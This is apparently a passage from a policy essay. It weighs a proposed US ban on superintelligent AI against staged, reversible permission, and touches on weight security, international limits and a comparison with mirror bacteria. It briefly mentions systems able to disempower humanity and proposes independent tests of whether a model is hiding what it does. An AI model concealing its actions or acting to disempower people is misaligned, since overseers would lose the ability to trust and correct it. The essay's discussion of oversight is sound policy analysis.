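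Withdrawing permission is easy while a model is only on a company's servers, as Fable 5 showed, but practically impossible once thieves have copied the model's weights or the developer has published them. Better security for the weights, one of Amodei's reasons for the delay, therefore helps keep a stage reversible. A government can order a company to delete a model, but the company's researchers will still know how they made it. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including ones anybody can download, to come increasingly close to today's frontier.

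That spread also limits what an American ban could achieve. The bill's penalties would give companies in the United States a strong reason to comply, but developers elsewhere could continue unless their governments agreed to stop them. The sponsors recognise this and call for international agreements. Until those exist, the ban might mostly delay development. The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to improve monitoring, though the bill would have to leave them enough access to advanced models. Staged limits would not bind outsiders either, and companies that signed up would have less reason to comply than under the ban, because Altman and Brockman propose no penalty.

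A ban on superintelligent AI would probably mean giving up much more than a ban on mirror bacteria. Chemists have other ways to make mirror molecules, while very capable AI might produce medicines and discoveries that people could not soon reach without it. Researchers could also learn less about the risks during a ban on AI. They can test many of the fears about mirror bacteria without creating any, but tests on weaker AI systems may not show how a much stronger one would behave.

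These differences favour staged permission for AI as long as people can contain a failed test, and a ban beyond that point, so the two proposals could be combined. The bill's second definition covers systems able to disempower humanity, for which no first stage is small, whatever safeguard the developer offers. Its first definition covers many systems that a regulator could let companies test in stages, with limits that somebody other than the developer checks. Placing the line low enough is hard, because a company that discovers it has crossed the line may already have built the system that the ban was meant to prevent.

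Sanders and Casar would end the pause once the regulator has its rules, but they call the ban permanent. Congress could repeal the ban, but by then it would be arguing with companies that stood to make a fortune about whether the evidence was good enough. It would be better to write the test into the law at the start. For example, the law could require independent testers to show, on systems just below the ban's threshold, that they can reliably detect when a model is hiding what it does. Passing would not prove that the next system was safe, but it would give Congress a reason to consider a small first stage.
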